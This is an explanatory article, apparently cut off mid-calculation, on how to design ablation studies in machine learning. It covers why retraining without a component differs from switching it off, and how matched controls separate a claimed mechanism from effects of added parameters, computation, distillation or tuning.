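# Retrained ablations and mechanism claims: how to test why a neural network component helps

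## What is claimed when a paper credits a mechanism?

In an ablation study, researchers remove or alter one part of an AI system and measure how the system's performance changes. This is the usual way to find out which parts of a new neural network design matter, and reviewers routinely ask for it. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) gathered the reviews of about 22,800 submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Nearly half of the submissions had at least one review that mentioned ablations. In 41 of 50 sampled papers whose reviewers had asked for a specific missing ablation, the authors accepted the request as valid.

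Researchers mostly run ablations to support an explanation. They introduce a component, which is a part of a model or its training that can be removed or replaced, such as a layer, a module or a loop, and report that models with it score higher. They also say which process causes the gain, and often name the component after that process, so a "memory" is said to help by remembering and a "planner" by planning. The statement that a component produces its gain through a particular process is a mechanism claim, and it can be false even when the gain is real.

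### An invented example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run starts with random parameter values, passes examples through the network in small batches, and after each batch adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The order of the examples is also random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so training the same design with a different seed usually produces a slightly different score.

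Suppose a team works on a network that answers questions about long documents. They measure progress against their existing model, the baseline, which answers 70 percent of test questions correctly on average. They add a "memory module", which stores earlier passages as lists of numbers and feeds them back in when the network processes later ones. The average rises to 72 percent. The team writes that the module improves question answering by letting the network recall earlier passages.

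That sentence contains three claims:

- The performance claim: the new system scores higher than the baseline.
- The component claim: the memory module causes the increase.
- The mechanism claim: the module causes the increase by storing and recalling earlier passages.

The mechanism claim implies the component claim, but not the reverse. Most problems arise when researchers collect evidence for the performance claim and then write as if they had tested the mechanism.

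### Beating the baseline

To support the performance claim, the team needs scores for both systems on the same tests. Even a performance claim is easy to overstate. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers claiming "state of the art" in their abstracts often exceeds 30 percent at major AI conferences. To examine the evidence such claims usually rest on, Oh compared the top models on ten public leaderboards in pairs. For each pair, Oh checked whether the winner's average lead was more than negligible given how much it varied from task to task, whether the winner won on more than 60 percent of the tasks, and whether reversing the ranking would require deleting more than a fifth of the tasks. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one check. Failing one check in three is a low bar for calling a comparison fragile, but none of the thresholds is strict.

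Even a large win would not settle whether the component caused it, because two whole systems rarely differ in only one respect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the typical proposed method as a bundle, for instance a new architecture, a custom loss (the error measure that training reduces) and extra data processing. If the memory team also cleaned its training data that year, the module may have contributed nothing to the two-point gain.

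### The gain

For the component claim the team needs a comparison in which the module is the only difference. They train the full design with several seeds, train the design without the module with several seeds, and subtract:

G = (mean score over seeds with the component) − (mean score over seeds without it)

Suppose the three runs with the module score 72.4, 71.5 and 72.1, and the three without it score 70.3, 69.4 and 70.3. The means are 72.0 and 70.0, so G = 2.0. A team that trained only one model of each kind could have reported a gain anywhere from 1.2 to 3.0, depending on which two runs it got. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists the single-seed ablation as a common failure and calls for the same seeds and statistics as in the main result. "Without" here means trained without the module from the start. Switching the module off in a trained model is a different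 measurement, although researchers call both ablation, as *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) notes.

G measures a difference in test scores, not what happens inside the network. Adding the module changes several things at once, and G combines their effects. Ignoring interactions, we can roughly write G = m + r, where m is the contribution of recalling earlier passages and r is the contribution of everything else that arrived with the module. The experiment found G = 2, which fits the team's explanation, m = 2 and r = 0, but fits m = 0 and r = 2 equally well. It also fits m = −1 and r = 3, where recall hurts and the other changes more than compensate. So a positive G does not show whether the named process helps or hurts. Running more seeds will give a more precise value of G but cannot separate m from r.

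### Four other sources of the two points

**Parameters.** Suppose the baseline has 100 million parameters and the module adds 20 million. The larger network can represent more complicated functions, so it may score higher whatever the module is designed to do. *Role-Guided MOE for Encoder-Level Pathology Representation Learning in WSI Classification* (2026) adds a set of parallel sub-networks, or "experts", to an existing image model used in classifying microscope slides. With experts that started from random values, the F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) rose from 0.725 to 0.791 on one dataset and from 0.546 to 0.585 on another. The full method reached 0.860 and 0.693. The randomly initialized experts therefore gave about half of the improvement on the first dataset and about a quarter on the second, and the paper attributes that part to added capacity.

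**Computation.** Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Most of a network's FLOPs occur in matrix multiplications, and multiplying an n-by-k matrix by a k-by-m matrix takes about 2nkm of them. Computation can grow without adding parameters, since applying the same block ten times takes ten times the FLOPs of applying it once. The memory module adds arithmetic at every step of the document, and that alone might be worth two points. The blog post *Ablations are really important* recommends tallying the number and dimensions of all matrix multiplications in both models, and treats any technique that changes the total as doubtful until someone has accounted for the difference.

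**Distillation.** In distillation, researchers train one model to imitate the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher. If the memory team trained its module to reproduce the internal states of a much larger model, removing the module would also remove the teacher, and G would measure the loss of both. In the pathology classifier, removing distillation caused a larger drop than removing any other part tested.

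**Tuning.** A training recipe is the set of choices a training run requires beyond the architecture, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The memory team spends three months adjusting the recipe with the module in place, then deletes the module and trains the smaller model under identical settings. Those settings suit the original design but may not suit the smaller one. Differences in code can also distort a comparison. According to *Ablations are really important*, two people who write the same standard network from scratch often get different performance, so a supposedly better technique may just be a better implementation.

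These explanations undermine different claims. If the two points come from parameters or computation, the component claim still holds because the module causes the gain, but the recall explanation is wrong, and any block of the same size might have had the same effect. If they come from the teacher or the tuning, the module may contribute nothing, and the component claim fails too. The team therefore has to give both designs the same teacher and an equally careful search for settings before it can credit the module. To credit recall, it needs a further test, such as training with a block of equal size that has no memory.

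The robotics paper *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) replaced its system's monitor with a timer and, in a separate test, replaced its selection of data with a random draw of 87 items out of 175. Each change lowered performance by between one and three points over all tasks combined. The timer's deficit was consistent and reached about five points on one task, so monitoring did help, but a good deal less than a reader might guess from seeing a monitor in the design.

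Authors can also say which claim they have tested. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that disabling a few attention heads, small units that move information between positions in a text, raised the arithmetic accuracy of the language model SmolLM3 from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. The paper then analyses a simplified model to show how training could produce heads that do harm, but adds that this theory "does not identify the mechanism responsible for the gains" in SmolLM3. Papers in interpretability, the neighbouring field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, often claim more than they have tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to grade 186 claims from that field, checking, for example, whether a paper had asserted a cause after observing only a correlation. Depending on the grading model, between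 34 and 51 percent of the claims went beyond what the method could support. The graders agreed only moderately, so the proportion is rough.

### Where ablation came from

The word "ablation" comes from biology, where physiologists removed part of an animal's brain and observed which abilities it lost. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, is usually credited with bringing the word to the field, in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. Engineers had designed every part of those systems, but nobody could tell how much each part contributed. Removing a part would show this, provided the system could still work, even poorly, without it.

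Speech researchers soon did more than remove one component at a time. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) tested every combination of four design choices on 60 simulated utterances. One choice was whether to process an utterance from left to right or outward from promising words. Each choice had two options, so there were 16 versions of the system. Statisticians call this a factorial design, and it shows when one choice helps only if combined with another.

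By 1988 the idea had reached machine learning. *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (Langley, 1988) borrowed the neuroscientists' term "lesions" for running a learning system with and without a component, and also recommended factorial designs. It held that with full control over the algorithm and an artificial environment, "there is no need for repeated observations or statistical tests", except for matters such as the order of the training examples. Modern networks start from random values and see their data in random order, so experiments on them normally do need repeated runs and statistical tests.

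A decade later, Langley (1999) observed in *Concrete and Abstract Models of Category Learning* that authors tend to assume a learning method succeeds because of its distinguishing features, and overlook causes such as careful encoding of the data or a well-crafted training regimen. The paper's counterexample is a study of word recognition by Howard Richman and Herbert Simon. Rival parallel and sequential models both fitted the experimental findings, and Richman and Simon attributed this success to the hierarchical representation of words that both used.

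### What a wrong explanation costs

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) is the best-known modern version of the complaint. It describes four bad habits in the field's papers, two of which bear directly on mechanism claims: presenting speculation as explanation, and failing to identify the sources of empirical gains. It argues that because reviewers reward novelty, authors propose many changes at once and skip the ablations. Sometimes a single change produces the whole gain, and readers wrongly believe that they need all of the changes. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is a study by Gábor Melis and colleagues of the LSTM, a network design for sequences that dates from 1997. A series of papers had credited improvements over the LSTM to elaborate new architectures. When Melis and colleagues tuned it as thoroughly as the newer designs, it outperformed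 them. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that the community might have gained more from learning the details of the tuning.

Wrong explanations also spread. Batch normalisation is a widely used technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. The 2015 paper that introduced it said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in the distribution of those signals as training proceeds. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the paper never specified how to measure this drift, and that some later work cast doubt on the account. By then other authors were citing the explanation as a well-known fact.

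Researchers base later designs on such accounts, so a wrong account can misdirect their work. If readers believe that recall produced the memory team's two points, the sensible next step is to build a bigger memory, then perhaps a faster way to search it. If the points came from the teacher, that effort goes into a part that does nothing. Meanwhile, a group that needs the two points but has no use for a memory never learns that it could have had them from distillation alone.

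The cost of computing excuses a missing ablation more easily than it excuses a confident explanation, since labelling a guess as a guess requires no experiment. Lipton and Steinhardt note that the 2012 paper behind the breakthrough in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and that some of them later proved unnecessary. But they concede that the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting would perhaps not have been worth it. They also warn that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Their model for labelling speculation is the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. All of that paper's long speculation about a parallel with sexual reproduction is in a section headed "Motivation".

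## Why retrain without the component instead of switching it off?

The gain G compares two sets of training runs. The memory team could instead switch off the memory module in a finished model and run the test questions again, which takes much less compute. This is called a post-hoc ablation. Training from scratch without the module is a retrained ablation. Suppose the full model scores 72.0, the same model with the module off scores 52.0, and models trained without the module average 70.0.

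Post-hoc cost = 72.0 − 52.0 = 20.0

Retrained cost = 72.0 − 70.0 = 2.0

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The post-hoc drop measures how heavily this particular model relies on the module. Its later layers learned to use the module's output, so they do badly without it. The retrained drop, G, measures how much worse a network does if it never had the module and could use all of training to find another solution. A paper that proposes a new design is usually making a claim about the retrained drop, so a reader who takes the 20 points as the module's contribution overestimates it tenfold.

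In principle, switching a component off after training should hurt performance at least as much as retraining without it. The model with the component switched off is one possible setting of the smaller network's weights, and good training of the smaller network should find a setting at least as good. Real training is imperfect, so this rule can fail. It also fails for components that act only during training, such as an extra loss term. The finished model doesn't contain the loss term, so only retraining can test it.

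### When other parts make up for the loss

Switching off a component after training can do little harm even when the component contributes a lot to the model's output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum. The model converts the final sum into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Because the outputs add up, the researchers could calculate how much each layer directly contributed to the logit of the highest-scoring word. They could also replace a layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and measure how far the logit fell.

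They ran both measurements on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They expected the replacement to lower the logit by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. When they knocked out the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 raised the logit of the same answer more than usual. Some late layers that normally lower the favoured word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that contributes 2.0 to the logit would appear to contribute only 0.6.

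In a simple model from the paper, a backup completely hides the effect of switching a component off. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the component's contribution and f is the backup's. In the intact network, x = u and f = 0, so the component supplies the whole output, y = u. Suppose the backup supplies u whenever x is missing. Setting x to zero then leaves y = u, so the measured effect is zero.

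Researchers had suspected that dropout causes this behaviour, since switching off random units in training might teach a network to keep spares. But McGrath and colleagues' model had trained without dropout. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account, in which no spare part switches on at all. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured the response of units further along. Within the normal range of the signal, a straight line described the response well:

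contribution of a unit = own part + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. Of 81 units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope works against the neurons even in the normal model. Removing the neurons' signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. The fitted lines also predicted responses at signal strengths that the researchers had held out of the fit. However, the researchers chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so we can't infer much from these results about how common units with negative slopes are in a whole model.

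*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also fits this account. It found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, even in ordinary use with nothing removed. It also found that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output, so weakening one layer automatically weakens the correction that follows.

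On either account, a small drop in performance when a component is switched off after training is poor evidence that the component does nothing. McGrath and colleagues warn that performance is more likely to hold up when the ablated component is more important.

Switching off a component can even improve performance, as with the attention heads whose removal improved SmolLM3's arithmetic. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* reports improvements for all twelve combinations of three models and four tasks, from 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. Its simplified model shows how a well-trained network could contain such heads. One task requires the network to ignore an input, and another requires it to multiply the same input by a. If the network cannot distinguish the tasks and both count equally, the best it can do is multiply by a/2, which is off by a/2 on each. If one head carries this input,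 switching it off removes the error on the first task and doubles it on the second. Someone who tested only the first task would call the head harmful, even though it is part of the best available solution for the two tasks together.

### When removal does extra damage

Post-hoc ablation can also make a part look far more important than it is, partly because the rest of the network receives signals unlike any it received in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by removing parts of the input rather than parts of the network. The paper evaluates methods meant to identify which pixels of a photograph matter to an image classifier. The usual test was to blank out the pixels that a method ranked highest and see how far accuracy fell. But a classifier trained on ordinary photographs was not trained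 on ones with blanked-out pixels, and its accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

One experiment blanked out 90 percent of the pixels at random in both the training and test images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A classifier trained on clean photographs scored 76.68 percent on clean test images and 0.5 percent on the blanked ones. New classifiers trained on blanked images averaged 63.53 percent over five runs. Blanking the pixels therefore lowered accuracy by about 76 points without retraining, but only about 13 points with it.

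Hooker and colleagues turned this into a procedure called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They blank out the pixels that a method ranks as important, train new classifiers, and measure how much accuracy drops. Three widely used methods that had seemed to work without retraining did no better under ROAR than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, clearly beat random choice.

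An experiment on an artificial dataset shows more clearly why retraining matters. The dataset had 16 input features, only four of which carried information, and the researchers removed the twelve useless ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve were gone.

ROAR also has weaknesses, some of which its inventors pointed out. The retrained classifier is a different model from the one whose decisions the method was supposed to explain. And if two pixels carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), several later studies found problems with filling the removed pixels with one fixed value. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores have a persistent "blurriness bias". These criticisms weaken ROAR's ranking of the methods more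 than the case for retraining, because the contrast between 0.5 and 63.53 percent supports retraining without any ranking.

### A second route through the network

Removing a component can also remove something that the rest of the network shares. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Qing Tian studied networks that label each of 4,096 positions in a sequence. In the main experiment, the sequence is a stretch of simulated chromosome with mixed ancestry, and each label identifies which of two populations the position comes from. A single position gives only weak evidence of its label, but the label changes just 0.29 times per sequence on average, so most sequences have the same label throughout. A network can therefore do much better by combining evidence from distant positions.

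The networks are convolutional, meaning each layer computes a position's new value from a few positions around it. Tian's networks have up to nine blocks of these layers. Each block uses positions spaced twice as far apart as those in the block before, a technique called dilation. An output can depend on 9 positions with one block and 2,049 with all nine. The obvious explanation for any benefit from the eight later blocks is that they supply distant context.

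The blocks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals:

z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is the value at one position, μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. If the layer computes μ and σ over the whole sequence, every output depends on every position, however far apart they are. In Tian's networks, any one distant value has only about 0.003% as much influence on an output as the value at the output's own position, but there are thousands of these small influences and they add up. Adding the same constant to every x leaves every z unchanged, so the combined influence of the other values must be equal and opposite to that of the position's own value.

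Because the same label tends to continue over many positions, the sequence-wide mean is very nearly what the network needs. Averaging thousands of weak clues reveals which label dominates. Tian also built an artificial version of the task for which the best achievable accuracy can be calculated. It is about 0.548 with 9 positions of context and 0.976 with the whole sequence. A one-block network with sequence-wide normalisation reached 0.967.

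To find out how this second route affects ablation, Tian measured the value of the eight later blocks by deleting them from a trained nine-block network and, separately, by training one-block networks from scratch. Each block adds its output to its input, so deleting a block passes the input through unchanged. Tian then repeated the comparison, changing only the normalisation layers. The table shows the accuracy lost without the eight blocks, at one level of difficulty.

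| How the layer computes μ and σ | Post-hoc cost | Retrained cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| At each position separately | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
| Over batches in training, then fixed | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence and across channels | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

The performance drop from post-hoc ablation is about the same in every row, while the drop when the network is retrained without the later blocks shrinks from 0.37 to 0.04 once the normalisation statistics span the sequence. Post-hoc ablation therefore could not distinguish networks that needed these blocks from networks that could do nearly as well without them. Averaged over five levels of difficulty, the post-hoc drop with sequence-wide normalisation was 0.3511 and the retrained drop was 0.0423, a ratio of 8.3. On real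 human chromosome data, the drops were 0.2919 and 0.0181, a ratio of 16.1.

Tian's explanation is that the deleted blocks take their normalisation layers with them. This cuts part of the sequence-wide route, and the surviving weights cannot get the same information from the normalisation that remains. The table does show that sequence-wide statistics cause the gap between the effect of deleting the blocks and the effect of retraining without them, but it is weaker evidence of how they do so. The full network might have gathered its context mainly through convolutions while the one-block network learned to use the mean instead, and the measured effects could be much the same. This uncertainty doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to build the extra blocks, because they add about 0.04 either way.

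Post-hoc ablation also gave a misleading trend. Tian removed only the blocks with the widest spacing and calculated how much of the accuracy above chance survived. With post-hoc ablation, the surviving share fell from 0.79 on the easiest version of the task to 0.28 on the hardest, which suggested that harder versions depended much more on long-range blocks. When Tian retrained the network without those blocks, the share fell only from 0.97 to 0.90.

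The factors of 8 and 16 are not general corrections, because Tian ran only three seeds per condition and the real data came from one chromosome and one pair of populations. The effect also depends on long runs of labels. With about ten label changes per sequence, the later blocks contributed 0.169 with sequence-wide normalisation and 0.215 without it, so normalisation could replace little of what they did. Only two of the thirteen published models Tian surveyed used this kind of normalisation after training. For models that do, Tian recommends repeating the attribution with statistics computed at each position, which takes one extra training run.

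### Pruned networks trained from scratch

Retraining had already undermined an accepted explanation of why pruning works. Researchers prune a network by training a large one, deleting the parts that seem least important, and training the rest a little longer (fine-tuning). The accepted explanation was that the small network inherits the large one's important weights. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested this by keeping the pruned network's shape but training it from random weights.

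When pruning removed whole channels or layers, keeping the inherited weights gave no advantage over training from scratch. One pruned image classifier reached 72.56 percent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. The same architecture trained from scratch reached 72.77 percent with as many passes through the data as the large network had, and 73.03 percent with more passes to account for the smaller network using less computation on each. Liu and colleagues concluded that the benefit of such pruning lies in the architecture it finds. For methods that delete individual weights, however, training from scratch was less accurate than fine-tuning on ImageNet.

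Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, objected that the comparison was unfair to the pruned networks because Liu and colleagues, following an earlier paper's recipe, had fine-tuned them for only 20 passes at a low, fixed learning rate. When Wang and colleagues used 90 passes and lowered the rate during training, the same pruned design reached 73.88 percent accuracy, against 73.62 percent from scratch. Across two networks and six degrees of pruning, the better of their two fine-tuning schedules beat training from scratch in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) also found that the result depends on whether the comparison allows a larger learning rate in fine-tuning.

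*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, tested the question on language models. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), pruned about half of it with each of six methods, and retrained each result on another 50 billion tokens. In every case, the pruned model did better than a model trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. When pruning removed whole layers, for example, the pruned model averaged 64.4 percent on eight benchmarks and the from-scratch model 60.7 percent.

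The researchers then trained the from-scratch models on all 250 billion tokens that the pruning route had used. With this larger budget, training from scratch beat layer removal by 66.2 to 64.4 percent, but still lost narrowly to methods that could delete individual weights. Inherited weights therefore helped a lot at one training budget but, for some kinds of pruning, didn't help at another. Because the result can depend on the training budget, a retrained comparison is definite only when the researchers report how much training each side received.

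### When switching off is the right test

Retraining would answer the wrong question when we want to know about a particular trained model. For example, an engineer who wants to compress a model needs to know which of its parts are risky to remove. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) investigated this for two small hybrid models in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. These models combine attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, with mechanisms whose computation grows in proportion to the length. One of the models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 6 layers of full attention and 18 of linear attention, a mechanism of the second kind.

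The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Skipping Qwen's 6 full-attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, and skipping its 18 linear-attention layers raised it to 268,337. The trained model therefore depends on both kinds of layer, but this does not show that a language model needs linear attention. Ordinary Transformers have none, and the study used one as its comparison model. Skipping a layer in Qwen also removes its feed-forward network, a separate set of calculations, so the increase in perplexity cannot be attributed to attention alone. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that removal after training is "not equivalent to training an architecture without that component".

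The results are still useful for compression. In the other model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, disabling the mechanism that uses less compute in the first third of the layers cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56.8 to 25.5 percent, about what guessing would give. Disabling it in the last third cut the score only to 53.8 percent. An engineer who wants to shrink the model should start with the last layers, then retrain it to recover the lost performance.

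Even for this purpose, post-hoc results need comparisons. Borobia and colleagues also removed 6 random layers of Qwen in each of five trials. In four of them, perplexity averaged 350, which is better than the 625 measured after removing the 6 attention layers. The other trial removed the very first layer and reached 204,370. That single trial raised the overall average to 41,154, which made removing attention look mild by comparison.

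Another good reason to switch parts off is that retraining can take too much compute. The study tested more than 84 conditions per model, and training a new language model for each would have been impractical. Researchers can also use post-hoc tests to study how a finished model arrives at its answers, for instance by deleting its latent thoughts (internal vectors used in place of written reasoning) at test time, or by altering how a fixed checkpoint of a recursive model runs. Such tests can establish what that model uses, but to show that a component makes a design better, researchers still have to train the design without it.

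## What should take the component's place?

If a team retrains a network without its memory module and puts nothing in the module's place, the comparison cannot separate the effect of recall, the claimed mechanism, from the effects of the module's parameters, computation and depth. To separate them, the team needs a matched control, which is a substitute that equals the module in some respect, such as parameters or computation, but cannot perform recall.

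| What takes the module's place | If the average stays at 72 | If it drops to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The module is unnecessary | Recall or sheer size produced the gain |
| A plain block with equal parameters | Any block with that many parameters would do | Parameter count does not explain the gain, but computation might |
| A plain block with equal computation | Extra arithmetic is enough | Computation does not explain the gain, but parameter count might |
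| The same module, recalling passages at random | Choosing what to recall does not matter | The choice of passages matters |
| The same module, recalling at fixed intervals | Learning when to recall does not matter | The learned timing matters |

### Equal parameters or equal computation

Ideally the plain block would match the module in both parameters and computation, but often no such block exists. In a plain language model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token (ignoring the computation for comparing tokens with each other). Many new components change this ratio of 2 FLOPs per parameter. A looped network that passes the text through the same layers four times uses about 8. A mixture of experts splits a layer into parallel sub-networks, and a small network called the router sends each token to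 one or two of them. If a fifth of the model's weights are active for any token, it uses about 0.4 FLOPs per parameter. A plain control uses about 2, so it can match the parameters or the computation of such a model, but not both.

*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) compares a looped language model with both controls. The models were small, trained on 100 million words and tested on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The looped model applied 12 layers four times and had 97 million parameters. The equal-parameter control was a plain 12-layer model, and the equal-computation control was a plain 48-layer model with about 350 million parameters. Over three seeds, the looped model averaged 76.16 percent, the 12-layer model 75.21 and the 48-layer model 70.80. Looping therefore improved the score by 0.95 points over the equal-parameter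 control and by 5.36 points over the equal-computation control. The 0.95-point difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

The larger figure is weaker evidence about looping than it seems, because 4.41 of the 5.36 points come from the control's own decline from 75.21 to 70.80. The plain models got worse as they got deeper, with 73.84 percent at 24 layers, even though their error on the training text kept falling. That pattern suggests overfitting, because the deeper models had more parameters than so little text could usefully train. By matching computation, the researchers introduced a difference of some 250 million parameters, and in this setting the extra parameters seem to have hurt performance.

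In other settings the extra parameters help. *CHASE* (2026) found that looped models predicted text better than plain models with equally many distinct layers, but worse than plain models with equal FLOPs, which have more parameters. This parameter gap grows quickly with the number of loops. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), every model performs 20 layers' worth of computation. The most looped one runs four layers once and two layers eight times, so it has about 31 percent of the parameters of a plain model of the same width.

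Researchers can match a mixture of experts to a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, in both parameters and total training computation, but only by training the mixture on more text. Total training computation is the computation per token times the number of tokens, and the mixture uses less computation per token. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared a dense model with expert models that had about 2 billion parameters, 20 percent of them active at a time. At equal parameters and training computation, the expert model's prediction error was 0.0064 bits per character lower, but it had trained on 4.6 times as much text.

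Li and colleagues then equalised the text as well, by training larger expert models on the dense model's text several times over. The expert models still predicted text better than the dense ones, but repetition hurt performance on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. A 7-billion-parameter expert model scored 32.92 percent after training on fresh text and 24.57 percent, about what guessing gives, after training on repeated text. So even with "strictly equal" resources, the models still differed in how many times they were trained on each passage.

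The result of comparing an expert model with a dense one can depend on which quantity the researchers hold equal. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, trained a small expert model with 295 million parameters, 124 million of them active for each token. On multilingual Wikipedia it reached a perplexity of 10.188, compared with 11.815 for a dense model with 124 million parameters and 10.071 for one with 295 million. The expert model was therefore much better than the dense model with equal active parameters and slightly worse than the one with equal total parameters, though the second difference is uncertain because Fan and colleagues ran each model only once. The amount of training matters too, as it did for pruned networks. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), expert models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after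 200 million tokens and better after 4 billion.

When no single control matches the component in both parameters and computation, a team can train an equal-parameter control and an equal-computation control and report both results. If the component beats both controls, neither quantity alone explains the gain. If it beats only one, the team should report which.

### Frozen and random choices

Some components make choices, and researchers credit the gain to the component learning to choose well. They can test this by keeping the component but preventing it from learning. This is one of the cleanest controls available because the number of parameters and the amount of computation stay the same.

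Fan and colleagues tested two replacements for the learned router in a model that sends each token to two of four experts. They trained one model normally, one with the router frozen at its random starting values, and one with the router re-randomised at every training step.

| Router | Perplexity, multilingual Wikipedia | Perplexity, English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.907 | 22.632 |
| Frozen at random values | 9.810 | 22.687 |
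| Randomised at every step | 11.752 | 26.879 |

The frozen router did about as well as the learned one, so learning where to send tokens contributed little or nothing. Keeping the assignments stable did matter. A frozen router keeps sending similar tokens to the same expert, so the experts can still specialise, and the rest of the network can learn to produce signals that suit the router. The experiment is therefore evidence against claims about learned routing, but not against claims about specialised experts.

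Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, used a series of such controls, each adding one property to the one before. They trained one-layer Transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. When they replaced the feed-forward layer with four experts, more of the computation moved to the attention layer. They measured this by deleting the feed-forward part of the trained model and counting the digits the model still got right. Post-hoc ablation suits this question because it is about where a trained model does its computing. Models trained with an ordinary feed-forward layer still got 11.9 percent of digits right after the deletion. With a layer only as wide as a single expert, the figure was 23.7 percent, so about 12 points came from giving each token less capacity. Four experts with a learned router raised it to 44.3 percent, so dividing the tokens among experts added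 another 21 points. With a frozen random router, it was 49.1 percent. Results varied by around ten points across the five seeds, so the frozen router's lead means little, but there was no sign that learning the router contributed to the shift.

### Fixed schedules

Another common claim is that a network benefits from deciding how long to work on each input. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a network a halting unit, which sets the probability of continuing after each step, and added a time penalty to the training loss. The obvious control gives every input the same number of steps. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tested this control on tasks such as addition and found that fixed repetition did at least as well as learned halting. Learning when to stop apparently added nothing to the benefit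 of the extra steps. Researchers have to choose the number of repeats for each task, but Graves's method also requires them to choose the time penalty for each task.

Learned halting can also pass this test. *RecurTrace* (2026) added it to a 1.7-billion-parameter looped model that answers mathematics questions. With a fixed number of loops, accuracy was 49.96 percent for one loop, 54.71 for two, 53.62 for eight and 47.54 for sixteen. Learned halting beat the best of these by 2.2 points at matched computation, over three seeds. If the paper had used sixteen loops as its control, the same model would have appeared to gain more than nine points, so the fixed schedule needs as much tuning as the learned one.

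Small differences in construction can also spoil this comparison, for example if the learned version has extra parameters or a different time penalty. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) avoids this by running every step in both versions and taking a weighted average of the predictions. The weights are either fixed numbers or functions of the input, and both versions have the same time penalty.

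### The arithmetic of a match

*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these controls to an elaborate design for sorting ultrasound images of various organs into ten classes. In the full design, a standard image network, MobileNetV3-Small, extracts features from each image, and a router sends them to two of four experts. A shared branch serves as a fallback, and a gate sets the mix of expert and shared output according to signs of uncertainty. The design also has an auxiliary classifier, which supplies one of the gate's signals, and a module that weights regions of the image.

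The plain substitute is a block that turns the image network's 576 channels into w channels and back again. It has two sets of weights, 576 × w and w × 576, so 1,152w in all. Song and colleagues chose w = 1,280:

Block weights: 1,152 × 1,280 ≈ 1.475 million

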